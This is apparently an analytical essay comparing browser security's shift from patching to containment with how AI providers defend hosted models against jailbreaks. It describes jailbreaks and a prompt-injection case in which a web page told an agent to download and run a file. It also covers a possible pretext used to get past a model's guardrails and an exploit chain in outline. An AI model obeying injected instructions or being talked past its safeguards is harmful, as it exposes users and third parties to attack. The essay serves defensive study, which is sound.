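# What browser security history teaches about defending deployed AI models against persistent attackers

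## Browser exploits, jailbreaks and the people who use them

Browser security protects web users from pages that attack their computers. Until about 2008, browser makers did this mainly by fixing flaws one at a time as people found them. They then began to assume that flaws would always remain, and rebuilt their browsers so that an attacker who broke in would gain little. Companies that offer AI models to the public now have a comparable problem. People keep finding ways to word requests so that a model helps with things it should refuse, and the companies keep trying to block them. Browser makers have a head start of nearly two decades, so their record is worth studying, though browsers and language models fail in rather different ways.

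### Why a browser is hard to defend

Browsers run code written by strangers. Most web pages include a program, usually in JavaScript, that the browser downloads and runs on the visitor's own machine. The browser also has to decode images and other files that an attacker may have malformed on purpose. *Browser Security*, a 2009 paper by Reis, Barth and Pizano, explains that attackers target browsers because the user's safety depends on a great deal of complex code, and any website can send input to it. The paper says that every browser had at some point contained a bug that let the operator of a malicious site take over a visitor's computer.

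A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do what its makers did not intend. An exploit is a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities. In *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*, Markovic (2026) counted 230 vulnerabilities that Google fixed in Chrome that September, even after eighteen years of work on the browser's security.

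The maker fixes a flaw with a patch, a corrected version of the faulty code. A patch protects only the people who install it, and the maker can write one only for a flaw it knows about. This is why a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers know about before the maker has a fix, is valuable. *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google patched the eighth Chrome zero-day of the year that attackers were already exploiting. An anonymous reporter had told the company about it only days before.

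### From a malicious page to control of the computer

An attack from late summer 2026 followed the usual course. Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon* (2026) describes BlueMoon, a ready-made attack kit that four espionage groups took up within days of one another. The first group, which the US government has tied to China's Ministry of State Security, emailed American NGOs, mining companies and commodity traders, sometimes posing as students looking for internships. Anyone who clicked the link saw a loading screen for several seconds while the attack ran, then landed on an ordinary site such as GitHub.

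The exploit began in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. To run code faster, V8 compiles it using assumptions about what kind of data a list holds. The exploit changed a list's contents while V8 was sorting it, which made V8 treat references to objects as plain numbers. The attacker used this confusion to read and write memory inside V8's own isolated area. A second flaw let the attacker escape that area and run arbitrary code in the renderer, the browser process that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen.

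An attacker who controlled the renderer still couldn't control the computer, because Chrome runs the renderer in a sandbox, a restricted environment where code has few privileges. To escape it, BlueMoon exploited a third flaw, in Windows, to raise the renderer's privileges enough to plant a command in the browser's main process. The command downloaded and ran a program of the attacker's choice. The first group used it to install a fake Google Gemini extension that recorded keystrokes, cookies and screenshots.

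An exploit chain is a sequence of exploits that each defeat one layer of defence. Microsoft found much the same stages in a North Korean group's attack on Chrome users in 2024 and called them typical. A chain fails if any of its exploits fails, and BlueMoon's least reliable one was the Windows exploit, which worked only on older versions. On a newer version, the attacker would have taken over the renderer but got no further. Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that one failure does not defeat the whole. Containment means designing a system to limit the harm from attacks that succeed, rather than only trying to prevent them. The sandbox is the standard example.

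Ordinary users had no patch for any of the three flaws when the attacks began, CyberScoop reported. "Zero-day" is a slightly loose description of the two browser flaws, though. Google's developers had put a fix for the first into Chrome's public source code on 7 August, and the first known attack came on 28 August, six days before the fix reached ordinary users. Proofpoint thinks the kit's author probably worked backwards from the published fixes. One of its researchers says in *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit* (Martin, 2026) that a four-week delay used to be tolerable because hardly anyone could turn a patch into an exploit that fast, and he suspects that AI has changed this. Google has since started moving Chrome to a two-week release cycle.

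### How companies protect a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users open an account, send text and get text back, and increasingly they let the model act as an agent that browses the web, runs programs and handles files. Someone who attacks the model's safeguards usually wants its help, which can be valuable. In OpenAI's own tests, its GPT-6 Astra model found unknown vulnerabilities and built a browser exploit chain that escaped a sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A user who got past that model's safeguards could, in principle, ask it for something like BlueMoon.

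Providers use several layers of defense against jailbreaks. The first is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is close to the attack success rate, but that rate counts only the harmful requests on which an attack obtains real help, and a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer.

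Refusal training is rarely the only layer of defense. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller, detector that screens a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and can block a response. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains such classifiers from a written list of what is and is not allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Few real cases are that clear. For example, the engineer who maintains a piece of software and a thief may use identical words to ask a model to look for flaws in it.

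According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. A wider margin causes more false positives, harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks. To reduce the disruption, Anthropic uses a fallback, sending blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered the safeguards, but at launch most questions on biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, regardless of who asked them.

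Account rules are the least technical layer. OpenAI may disable an account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, according to a post that The AI Brief reprinted as *Our commitment to community safety*. Providers also vary safeguards by customer. OpenAI handles accounts it rates as higher risk more conservatively. Anthropic also relaxes restrictions for some customers. Organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, a less restricted version of the same underlying model as Fable (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Monitoring after the fact supports these measures, and Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic on its strongest models for this purpose.

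### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that it gives help it should refuse. It can be as simple as odd capitalisation or as elaborate as a long invented scenario, and jailbreaks differ greatly in what help they obtain.

In the mustard example, suppose a provider forbade all help with making mustard and, to be safe, also blocked most questions about vinegar. A user who coaxes out a recipe for vinaigrette has breached the safety margin but obtained nothing that matters, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak might get the model to explain Dijon mustard when the request is written as a nursery rhyme, but fail for every other kind of mustard. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across most harmful requests in a domain, such as an opening paragraph after which the model answers practically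 any question about mustard-making. Studies set the exact threshold differently. In Anthropic's first public contest, one method had to produce detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and in its second, to all eight.

A jailbreak's breadth matters because harmful projects have many steps, and someone who has to find a new trick for each may give up. In its draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic also scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. If the gain over existing tools is zero, the scoring stops there. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else could would have been dangerous, but finding it today would score zero because every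 scanner detects it.

This seems right, but Anthropic has a stake in how severe jailbreaks are judged to be. It published the scale just after a dispute in which the US government had restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that the company considered minor. Another problem with measuring from what other models can already do is that each new failure looks milder when safeguards across the industry are worse.

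### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in content that a model reads, in order to hijack the user's AI agent. In 2024, for example, the security researcher Johann Rehberger made a web page whose single sentence told Claude to download a file and launch it. Anthropic had just released a demonstration version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. Willison, who describes the case on his weblog, thought the attack was "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work".

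Prompt injection works because a language model has no separate channel for instructions. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that developers' instructions and users' input are both written in plain language, so the model receives them as one run of text. Text from a web page is added to the same input.

Sources disagree about what "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" mean. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* corrects its author's earlier misunderstanding of the terms, and now uses "prompt injection" for overriding a developer's instructions, which either a user or an outsider can do. OWASP and MITRE, which publish widely used catalogues of security threats, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as Pillar Security notes. That makes some sense, since both attacks consist of words that a model should not have obeyed. But for anyone designing a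 defence, who is attacking whom matters more than how the attack is classified.

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the provider's rules, and the people harmed are usually others. The provider can watch and close the user's account, but the user has every reason to lie, retry and open another. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user through the user's own agent, just as a malicious page attacks a visitor through the visitor's browser. The user is the victim and would welcome a stronger defence. The attacker may have no account to close, and one malicious page can hijack every agent that reads it. Banning accounts is therefore some use against jailbreakers but no use against the author of such a page. Asking the user to confirm a risky action may stop an injection but will never stop a jailbreak.

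### Who attacks, and with what

Security researchers worry most about attackers' adaptability and persistence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence in place and changes the attack to suit it, while a persistent one keeps trying after failures and has the time, money and many accounts needed to do so. How adaptive and persistent a provider's attackers are depends on their goals and resources.

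Hobbyists are the most visible group. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025, nearly 14,000 people tried, and the company eventually paid $55,000 to the four who got through every question. Hobbyists have time and ingenuity but not much money. Many will tell the maker what they found, especially if it offers a bug bounty, a payment to outsiders who report flaws. Others post their findings online, where people with worse intentions can use them.

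Fraudsters and other ordinary criminals want money, so they should stop when an attack costs more than it brings in or when another tool does the job more cheaply. Much fraud doesn't require anything that only a safeguarded frontier model can provide. But Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to work to get around its safeguards.

Criminal resellers break something once and sell it many times. The clearest evidence so far is Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that The Hacker News (2026) reported on in March 2026. The security company iVerify described it as a case of spyware-grade tools passing from commercial surveillance vendors to states and finally to mass-scale criminal operations. Nobody has established how the kit changed hands. BlueMoon may have a similar history, since Martin's report leaves open whether a contractor, the Chinese state or a wider market supplied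 the groups that used it. With resale, the buyer needs only money, and the seller can spread the cost of discovery over many customers.

It is harder to estimate what a jailbreak is worth to terrorists, because they do not need a profit and a single success may be enough. Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are meant to stop individuals or groups with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who might get the expertise they lack from a model. By June 2026 the company was also concerned about well-resourced actors seeking help with dangerous biology, and gave this as one reason for blocking so much of the subject.

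States have the largest budgets and the most alternatives. They can hire experts, buy exploits or run their own models, so a jailbreak may save them time more than it gives them anything new. They may still use one. BlueMoon's code contains comments and debugging notes of the kind AI agents leave, and it refers to a Google contest for people who find flaws in V8. Proofpoint could not tell whether the developers had really worked within the contest or had mentioned it as a pretext to get past a model's guardrails. If it was a pretext, a jailbreak helped build a browser exploit chain, but the evidence is only suggestive. Companies, at least as much as governments, may also want to copy a model. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities to train rival models in authoritarian countries.

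No provider expects to keep all these people out. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not appear possible today. The company aims to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive, and to catch the rest by monitoring. In 2009, Reis and colleagues described a similar goal for Chrome, which was to make attacks difficult enough to deter attackers.

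Browser and model defences can differ even when the aims are similar, which leaves two questions. The first is whether jailbreak defence is really moving from patching to containment. When Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, which looks a lot like a patch. Reserving the less restricted version of a model for vetted organisations looks more like containment. The second question is what attackers' costs imply for a model that hundreds of millions of people use. The cost to break is the expected amount an attacker must spend to find one working attack. Even a high cost may not be high enough if thousands of people can reuse the result. Every safeguard that raises this cost also burdens users who mean no harm.

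## How browsers moved from patching to containment

### One process for everything

For their first fifteen years, beginning with NCSA Mosaic in 1993, web browsers generally ran as a single process, the unit that an operating system uses to keep one running program's memory apart from another's. Code that decoded images from unknown websites ran in the same process as code that opened the user's files. An attacker who took over any part of the browser therefore controlled all of it, and could usually do anything else the user could do on that computer. In 2008, Barth, Jackson and Reis, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, listed Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1 among the browsers that still worked this way. On Windows Vista, a special mode stopped Internet Explorer from writing to the user's files, but an attacker could still read them and send them elsewhere.

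Such a browser depended on patches, and many users didn't install them promptly. In mid-2008, 45.2% of Google's visitors had an out-of-date browser, according to Dark Reading's *Google Chrome Update Scheme Beats Firefox, Safari, Opera*. An attacker who had a flaw to exploit needed little else. Barth and colleagues estimated that a domain name, a certificate and a host cost about $5 in total, and in an earlier study they had drawn a quarter of a million visitors to a site for about $50.

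### The 2008 design

Google's engineers stopped expecting to keep every attacker out of the browser. They designed Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, on the assumption that the user had already opened a malicious page and that the attacker knew of an unpatched flaw. They then tried to stop the attacker from installing software that would outlast the browsing session, recording what the user typed into other programs, or stealing files.

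Chrome's developers split the browser in two. The rendering engine, or renderer, processes a website's content, which includes parsing the page, running its JavaScript and decoding its images. This work is complicated and had produced many flaws. The browser kernel, which Chrome's developers now call the browser process, keeps the cookies and saved passwords, fetches data from the network and manages the windows. The kernel has the user's full authority, while the renderer runs in a sandbox with almost none.

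On Windows, the renderer runs with a restricted copy of the user's security credentials, so Windows denies nearly all its attempts to open files. The renderer has to send the browser kernel a message to do most things beyond computation. It draws each page in memory, and the kernel copies the image to the screen. The kernel receives every keystroke and passes on only those that the user types into the page. If a site requests a file, the kernel opens a file picker and treats the user's choice as permission to upload that file. It saves downloads only in a designated folder. It fetches web pages on request but generally refuses requests for files on the user's disk.

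The browser kernel downloads the small icon that identifies a site but has a renderer decode even that image. The renderer returns plain pixels, so a malformed icon can compromise only the renderer.

The designers openly described what they had left unprotected. An attacker who controlled the renderer could still act as any website, and so could read every site's cookies and the user's saved passwords, or reach servers behind a company's firewall. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges, because their makers had written them to run that way. The sandbox also relied on Windows to enforce its restrictions, so it could not protect against a flaw in Windows' own security, as the Chromium Blog (2008) acknowledged. The BlueMoon kit escaped the sandbox through such a flaw in 2026.

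Most of these gaps came from a decision not to break websites. Several research browsers of the time isolated sites from one another more strictly, but they couldn't display much of the existing web, and few people would use a browser that failed on their favourite sites. Chrome's team placed its security boundary where existing sites would still work. The new browser passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests, and the team visited the 500 most popular sites by hand to find and fix remaining problems.

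### Testing the design on old flaws

To estimate how much the sandbox would help, Barth and colleagues took the 129 vulnerabilities that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched between July 2007 and July 2008. They classified each by the part of Chromium where it would have occurred, and 87 of them (67.4%) would have been in the renderer.

Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 (70.4%) would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox would have confined the attacker. Another 11 would have been in the kernel, and the researchers couldn't place the remaining five. Eight of the 11 kernel flaws came from failing to check requests that the browser passed to the operating system. A browser has to pass on such requests eventually, so sandboxing more of the browser wouldn't have helped. The researchers concluded that their design already captured most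 of the benefit sandboxing could offer.

This test was sensible but hypothetical, and it used other companies' bugs. The counts were also rough, since a single Firefox entry could stand for 20 or 30 separate bugs. A bigger problem is that the flaws dated from a time when attackers had no reason to prefer one part of a browser over another. Once compromising the renderer gained them less, they had a reason to study the kernel and Windows more closely. Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) admitted in their public announcement that the number of vulnerabilities was not an ideal measure.

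The team also tested the design against a real flaw, which they learned of after building the sandbox but before releasing Chrome. The flaw was in how the renderer handled XML, a format for structured data, and it let a malicious page pull in the contents of other addresses. When the team tried the attack, the kernel blocked the request for a local file but fetched pages from other websites, as they had designed it to. Later versions didn't always protect local files. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a flaw that would have let a hijacked renderer trick the browser into reading them. It had been in the code for more than 13 years when an AI tool found it.

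### Patching faster

Google kept patching after it adopted containment, and the same team worked on both. To explain why, Reis and colleagues attributed the danger to users to three factors: how severe flaws are, how long users run unpatched versions, and how often they meet malicious pages. The sandbox dealt only with severity, but Reis and colleagues argued that improvements in the three factors multiply. If they're right, halving all three would cut the danger to an eighth.

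The slowest step in issuing a patch was often checking that it hadn't broken something else, so the team automated that check. Every code change had to go through thousands of tests, and a system called ChromeBot loaded a million websites in each candidate version to look for crashes and memory errors. Chrome also delivered updates automatically, checking for them every five hours. It offered each new version to a fraction of users first, in case of trouble. It installed the new version beside the old one and switched over the next time the user started the browser, so nobody had to click anything or watch a progress bar.

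Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, compared this with other browsers' methods, using the version numbers that browsers report when they visit Google. Three weeks after a release, 97% of Chrome users had the latest version, compared with 85% for Firefox (Frei 2009, *New Browser Security Paper*), 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera (SC Media, *Chrome most updated browser*). Opera's users had to reinstall the whole program to update it. Duebendorfer worked for Google, and Chrome was less than a year old, so its users may have been unusually keen on new software. But they couldn't turn automatic updates off, and enthusiasm is unlikely to explain the 73-point gap between Chrome and Opera.

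To reduce exposure, Chrome warned users before they opened a page on a known malicious site. It checked each address against a downloaded list of shortened fingerprints and contacted Google only when one matched, so that Google wouldn't learn every page a person visited. The list was never complete, and in January 2009 a human error flagged every address on the web as dangerous.

Restarts are now a weak point in automatic updating. Google says it can assess, fix, test and release a patch in one or two days, but the patch doesn't take effect until the user restarts the browser, which people put off. The company is developing "dynamic patching", which would replace most of Chrome's background processes while the browser keeps running. In July 2026 it was also piloting two security releases a week.

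### Separating websites from each other

The 2008 design protected the computer from the web but did little to protect websites from each other. Chrome usually ran different sites in different renderers. But many pages embed part of another site, such as an advertisement or a payment form, in a frame, and Chrome ran the page and the frame in the same renderer. Only checks inside that renderer stopped one site from reading the other's data. The engineers were assuming that software could keep data secret from other code in the same process.

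Ordinary bugs had undermined this assumption for years. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) counted 94 flaws reported in Chrome between 2014 and 2018 that let one site access another's pages. Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in January 2018, was worse because it didn't need a browser bug. Modern processors guess what a program will do next and start doing it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can detect these traces by timing memory reads. Researchers showed that JavaScript on a web page could use this method to read data elsewhere in its own process.

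Browser makers couldn't fix the processors, so they tried to make the attack harder. They gave web pages less precise clocks, but attackers could build their own clocks or amplify the timing differences. Changes to the JavaScript compiler slowed some workloads by up to 15% and still missed variants of the attack. The Hacker News (2021) called the patches a "band-aid".

Chrome's engineers responded with site isolation. They now assumed that a malicious page could read everything in its own process, so they tried to keep anything worth stealing out of that process. Each renderer handles pages from only one site. If a page contains a frame from another site, a different renderer draws the frame, and a separate process combines the results. The browser process records which site each renderer belongs to and doesn't send it another site's cookies or passwords. It can also shut down a renderer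 that requests them, because a properly working renderer never would.

Pages may legitimately load images and scripts from other sites, so a malicious page could request someone's private data as if it were an image. The image would fail to load, but the data would already be in the renderer's memory. Chrome therefore checks each response and withholds files from the renderer if they are clearly web pages or structured data. When the file type is unclear, Chrome lets the file through to avoid breaking sites that label their files wrongly.

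Site Isolation took five years and about 350 contributors, who changed or added some 450,000 lines of code. Contributors had to redesign even the command to find a word on a page, since the page might now be in several processes. In July 2018, Reis announced in *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018) that Site Isolation was on by default for desktop users. The project had begun as a defence against bugs in the renderer, well before anyone on the team knew about Spectre. This may be the best argument for containment in browser history, because a defence built against one kind of attack also worked against a kind that its builders hadn't imagined.

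The overhead was smaller than the engineers had feared. Among real users, the typical number of renderers rose from 4.4 to 6.2, total memory use rose by 9–13%, and pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content. Chrome could also restore the precise clocks and drop the compiler changes. In the six months after the launch, the team received two reports of flaws that let one site read another's pages, down from nine in the six months before, which is encouraging although the numbers are small.

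Site isolation left some data exposed. Images and video from other sites still enter the renderer, and two services at different addresses under the same site can still share a renderer. Site isolation also can't stop attacks that read across processes, which only the operating system and the hardware can prevent. Reis and colleagues had already seen 14 bugs that exposed images or media from other sites and five that leaked information across processes through timing, and they expected more of both. Phones got less protection because they have less memory. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* says that Chrome on Android isolates only the sites that users log into.

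Other browsers had the same weakness. Firefox spread web pages across up to eight processes, so pages from different sites could share a process. Mozilla started work on site isolation in April 2018 and began releasing it in May 2021. Safari also used several processes, but Reis and colleagues listed it among the browsers that had not limited each process to a particular site.

### The limits of sandboxing

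By 2020, Chrome's security team doubted that more containment would be enough. Chromium's *Memory safety* says that site isolation had kept the team "just" ahead of attackers, but that "we are reaching the limits of sandboxing and site isolation." Google's *An update on Memory Safety in Chrome* (2021) repeated the warning.

The problem was that Chrome can't isolate anything smaller than a process in this way, and each process uses memory. On Android, extra processes make the phone close other apps and tabs in the background. The team's example was the network service, which reads complicated data from anyone on the internet and serves every site at once. Giving each site its own network service would have greatly reduced the harm from a break-in, but it would have multiplied the number of processes. The team decided that removing bugs at the source would take fewer resources.

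This was feasible because the bugs had a common cause. The Chromium project examined 912 serious bugs that had reached ordinary users since 2015 and found that around 70% were memory errors. (This figure is unrelated to the 70% in the 2008 test.) Most of Chrome is written in C++, a fast language that lets programmers work directly with memory addresses, called pointers. A program that follows a wrong pointer can read or overwrite unrelated data, and attackers can often exploit this to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors.

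These limits were particular to Chrome, which had been adding sandbox barriers for twelve years. Palmer (2021), a member of Chrome's security team, said in the talk *The Limits Of Sandboxing And Next Steps* that Chromium was near the practical limit of sandboxing, but that other developers' software might still have plenty to gain from it. Chrome's experience therefore doesn't show that containment has little to offer other software.

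Chrome's developers already had a rule for deciding where containment was necessary. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows code to combine no more than two of "untrustworthy inputs", "unsafe implementation language" and "high privilege". A bug in code that combines all three is likely to be serious, so the security team will generally not approve new code that does. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019 and notes that it resembles his own warning about AI agents.

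Suppose a developer wants the browser process to display a PNG image from the web. PNG files are complicated, and the old decoder was written in an unsafe language. The developer could comply by using a decoder written in a safe language, or by decoding the image in a sandbox and passing the resulting pixels to the browser process, much as Chrome did with site icons in 2008. They could also comply by accepting only files with cryptographic proof that they come from a trusted company, though this wouldn't help with images from arbitrary websites.

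Chromium acknowledges that the rule has kept developers from shipping some features because starting another process would have used too many resources. The rule also applies more strictly to new code than to old code. On Windows, for example, the networking process is written in C++, handles untrusted data and does not run in a sandbox by default. The team was still experimenting with a sandbox for it in early 2026, according to Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* (2026).

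### Making old bugs harder to use

Rewriting a browser takes many years, so Google also looked for ways to make the bugs in its existing C++ less useful to attackers. Half of the memory errors were use-after-free bugs, in which one part of a program frees a piece of memory and another part keeps using a pointer to it. If an attacker can fill that memory with new data, the program will treat the data as the old object. Google's *Use-after-freedom* (2022) explains that these bugs usually arise when one programmer makes a reasonable assumption about how long an object will last, and someone else's later change makes it false. More careful programming is therefore unlikely to get rid of them.

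Google's remedy, MiraclePtr, is a replacement for ordinary pointers. Each piece of memory carries a hidden count of the MiraclePtr pointers to it. If the program frees the memory while the count is above zero, Chrome quarantines it, overwrites its contents and doesn't reuse it until the count reaches zero. The bug remains and may still crash the browser, but the attacker can no longer put anything useful in the freed memory.

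Google's engineers replaced more than 15,000 pointers, starting with the browser process. An attacker who has taken over a renderer often attacks this process next, but has much less control over its memory than over the renderer's. The engineers saw the sandbox escape as a bottleneck, where a given amount of work would block the most attacks.

According to Google's *MiraclePtr* (2024), the company had received 168 reports since the launch of use-after-free bugs outside the sandboxed renderer on platforms where MiraclePtr was running. MiraclePtr had made 57% of these bugs harmless, slightly more than the 50% Google expected. Most of the overhead was memory. The hidden count takes only four bytes, but Chrome allocates memory in fixed sizes, so data that exactly filled a 4,096-byte slot now needs a 5,120-byte one. The browser process used 5.5–8% more memory on desktop computers and about 2%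 more on Android.

The remaining 43% got through largely because MiraclePtr covers only some kinds of pointer and some of the code. It also helped with patching, because a program that touches quarantined memory usually crashes in a recognisable way. By investigating such crashes, the team found five of the six critical flaws identified in the standard version of Chrome in one year. In Chrome 105, Google fixed a flaw it had found this way. Months later, it caught attackers exploiting the same flaw in another Chromium-based browser whose makers hadn't yet released the fix.

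Use-after-free bugs still occur. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the release notes for Chrome 153, lists critical ones in WebGL, which lets web pages draw 3D graphics. Google is extending MiraclePtr to more graphics code and deploying a related system, MiracleObject, that it hopes will neutralise up to 90% of such bugs in the main part of the graphics process. It accepts that this will slow some operations.

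### A sandbox for the JavaScript engine

MiraclePtr does little to protect V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Every Chrome exploit that Google caught attackers using from 2021 to 2023 began with a memory error in the renderer, and 60% of those errors were in V8. V8's developers argued in 2024 that a memory-safe language wouldn't solve the problem.

A function might go through a list of 101 items, convert each item to a number and write a word in its place. This conversion can run code supplied by the web page, and a malicious page can use that code to shrink the list to a single item. The function has already checked that the last item exists, so it still writes to that item's old location, which may now hold something else. Writing the function in Rust would probably prevent this error. But V8 also translates JavaScript into machine code while the page is running, and leaves out checks that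 it classifies as unnecessary. If one of those checks was needed, the machine code is unsafe, whatever language V8 is written in.

V8's developers could turn off its compilers, but only about half of the exploited bugs in V8 were there. Removing the compilers and rewriting everything else in a safe language could work, but would make heavy computations 1.5 to 10 times slower, or worse. Instead, the developers assumed that attackers would gain full control of the memory where V8 keeps its objects, and tried to confine the attackers to that memory.

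This V8 sandbox is separate from the one around the renderer. V8 reserves a large range of addresses, usually a terabyte, and fills only a small part of it with data. An object in the range refers to anything else there by storing the target's distance from the start of the range, in a number with too few bits to reach past the end. It refers to anything outside by storing the number of an entry in a protected table. Because these values replace ordinary pointers, an attacker who overwrites one can't simply aim it at the rest of the process.

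The sandbox typically slows Chrome by about 1% or less, but its protection is incomplete. V8's developers assume that attackers can still read memory outside the sandbox, and try only to stop them from corrupting it. The OffensiveCon talk *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024) said that the sandbox added a step to the typical exploit chain, but left open how hard that step would be for attackers. BlueMoon's second exploit completed that step, so at least one group could do it by 2026.

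The evidence on how well this sandbox works is mixed. In 2025, Chromium's security team was "cautiously excited" that most bypasses were known problems or came from old code that was easy to fix. Sharma, Balaji and colleagues (2026) say in *Mohabi* that attackers have frequently bypassed both this sandbox and a similar one in Safari, and that neither is sound. They built a stricter version for Firefox, so they have an interest in the comparison. Their system puts the whole JavaScript engine in a sandbox and uses a separate checker to ensure that all the code inside follows the rules. It slowed Firefox by about 24% on standard benchmarks. Browser makers compete on speed, so a slowdown that large would be hard to justify to users who have never been attacked.

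Some companies make the slower browser optional. In 2022 Apple introduced Lockdown Mode, a setting that turns off Safari's translation of JavaScript into machine code, and Microsoft has a similar mode for Edge. This helps people who have reason to expect an attack, but according to Sharma and colleagues, five of the 12 exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine in 2025 would have worked even with this translation turned off.

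### Moving to memory-safe code

For the rest of the browser, Google's long-term plan is to replace C++ with Rust where it matters most. It is starting with parts that have a long record of bugs, especially those that read complicated files. By the end of 2025, Chrome had switched to Rust for reading PNG images and JSON, a common data format. Site isolation depends on a component that decides which renderer may have which site's data, and in early 2026 the team began moving that component to Rust. Rust also eases the shortage of processes, because the Rule of 2 lets safe code handle untrustworthy data with high privilege, without its own sandbox.

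The move is at an early stage. In July 2026 Google said that the vast majority of Chromium's code was still in C++. It reported more progress on a smaller step, changing the C++ so that each reference to a block of memory also records the block's size. Of the code that Chrome's own developers write, 97% now compiles without triggering strict warnings about unsafe access to such blocks. That figure covers only one class of memory error and excludes the roughly 1,700 outside components that Google ships to users in some form.

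Google also expects that protections which run alongside the C++ code, such as MiraclePtr, will bring diminishing returns within the next few years. It said something similar about sandboxing in 2020. It is not yet clear whether Rust will stay effective for longer. Chrome 153 already had to fix a flaw publicly listed as "Type confusion in Rust", meaning that the program mistook one kind of data for another. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-87528*, a malicious page might have been able to use the flaw to run code outside the sandbox.

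## Measurements of browser exploits, their supply and price

Every layer that browser makers added after 2008 gave attackers another barrier to get through, so attacking a browser should have become more expensive. This is hard to check because attackers don't publish their costs. Researchers have to rely on reported bugs, the attacks that defenders catch and the prices that buyers advertise, all of which can change for reasons unrelated to containment.

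### Reported bugs

Lim, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *SoK: On the Analysis of Web Browser Security*, studied ten years of publicly reported bugs in the major browsers alongside a timeline of the defences each browser had added. Memory errors were the main problem throughout. As browsers made use-after-free bugs harder to exploit in the code that handles a page's structure, attackers turned to memory errors in the JavaScript engine. This suggests that the defences worked where browser makers applied them, but it doesn't show how much more an attacker had to spend overall, since the JavaScript engine may have been nearly as easy to exploit.

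Bug counts also rise when more people look for bugs, and browser makers count them differently. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla listed 316 bugs for Firefox 150, released in April 2026, under three CVE numbers, the identifiers used in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Some other browser makers don't assign CVE numbers to bugs they find themselves. Comparing browsers by CVE count would therefore mostly measure how each company assigns the numbers.

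### Attacks that defenders caught

In *The More You Know, The More You Know You Don't Know* (2022), Maddie Stone of Google's Project Zero counted 58 zero-days that attackers were known to have used in 2021, up from 25 the year before. Stone thought most of the increase came from better detection and disclosure. Apple and the Android team, for example, had only recently begun to say in their security notes which flaws attackers were already using.

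A different Google team published the latest full-year figures in *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counting 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, or at most eight flaws, a historic low. The team took this as a sign that browser hardening was working, but it also thought attackers had become better at hiding, which would also lower the count. The low may not have lasted, because Kovacs counted eight exploited zero-days in Chrome alone by November 2026, though the two sources may classify flaws differently.

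These figures are also hard to interpret because they count flaws, and containment forces attackers to use several flaws in each attack. If a browser adds a layer of containment, its zero-day count could therefore rise even as attacks on it fall. Charrier and colleagues gave longer exploit chains as one reason the count for mobile operating systems rose from 9 to 15 in 2025.

All the browser sandbox escapes that the team examined in 2025 relied on particular operating systems or hardware, and none was a generic break of the browser's own sandbox. One went through the graphics software for Qualcomm chips, so it didn't work on phones with other chips. An attacker who wants to reach everyone therefore has to buy or build several escapes, which raises the cost even if each one is no harder to find than before.

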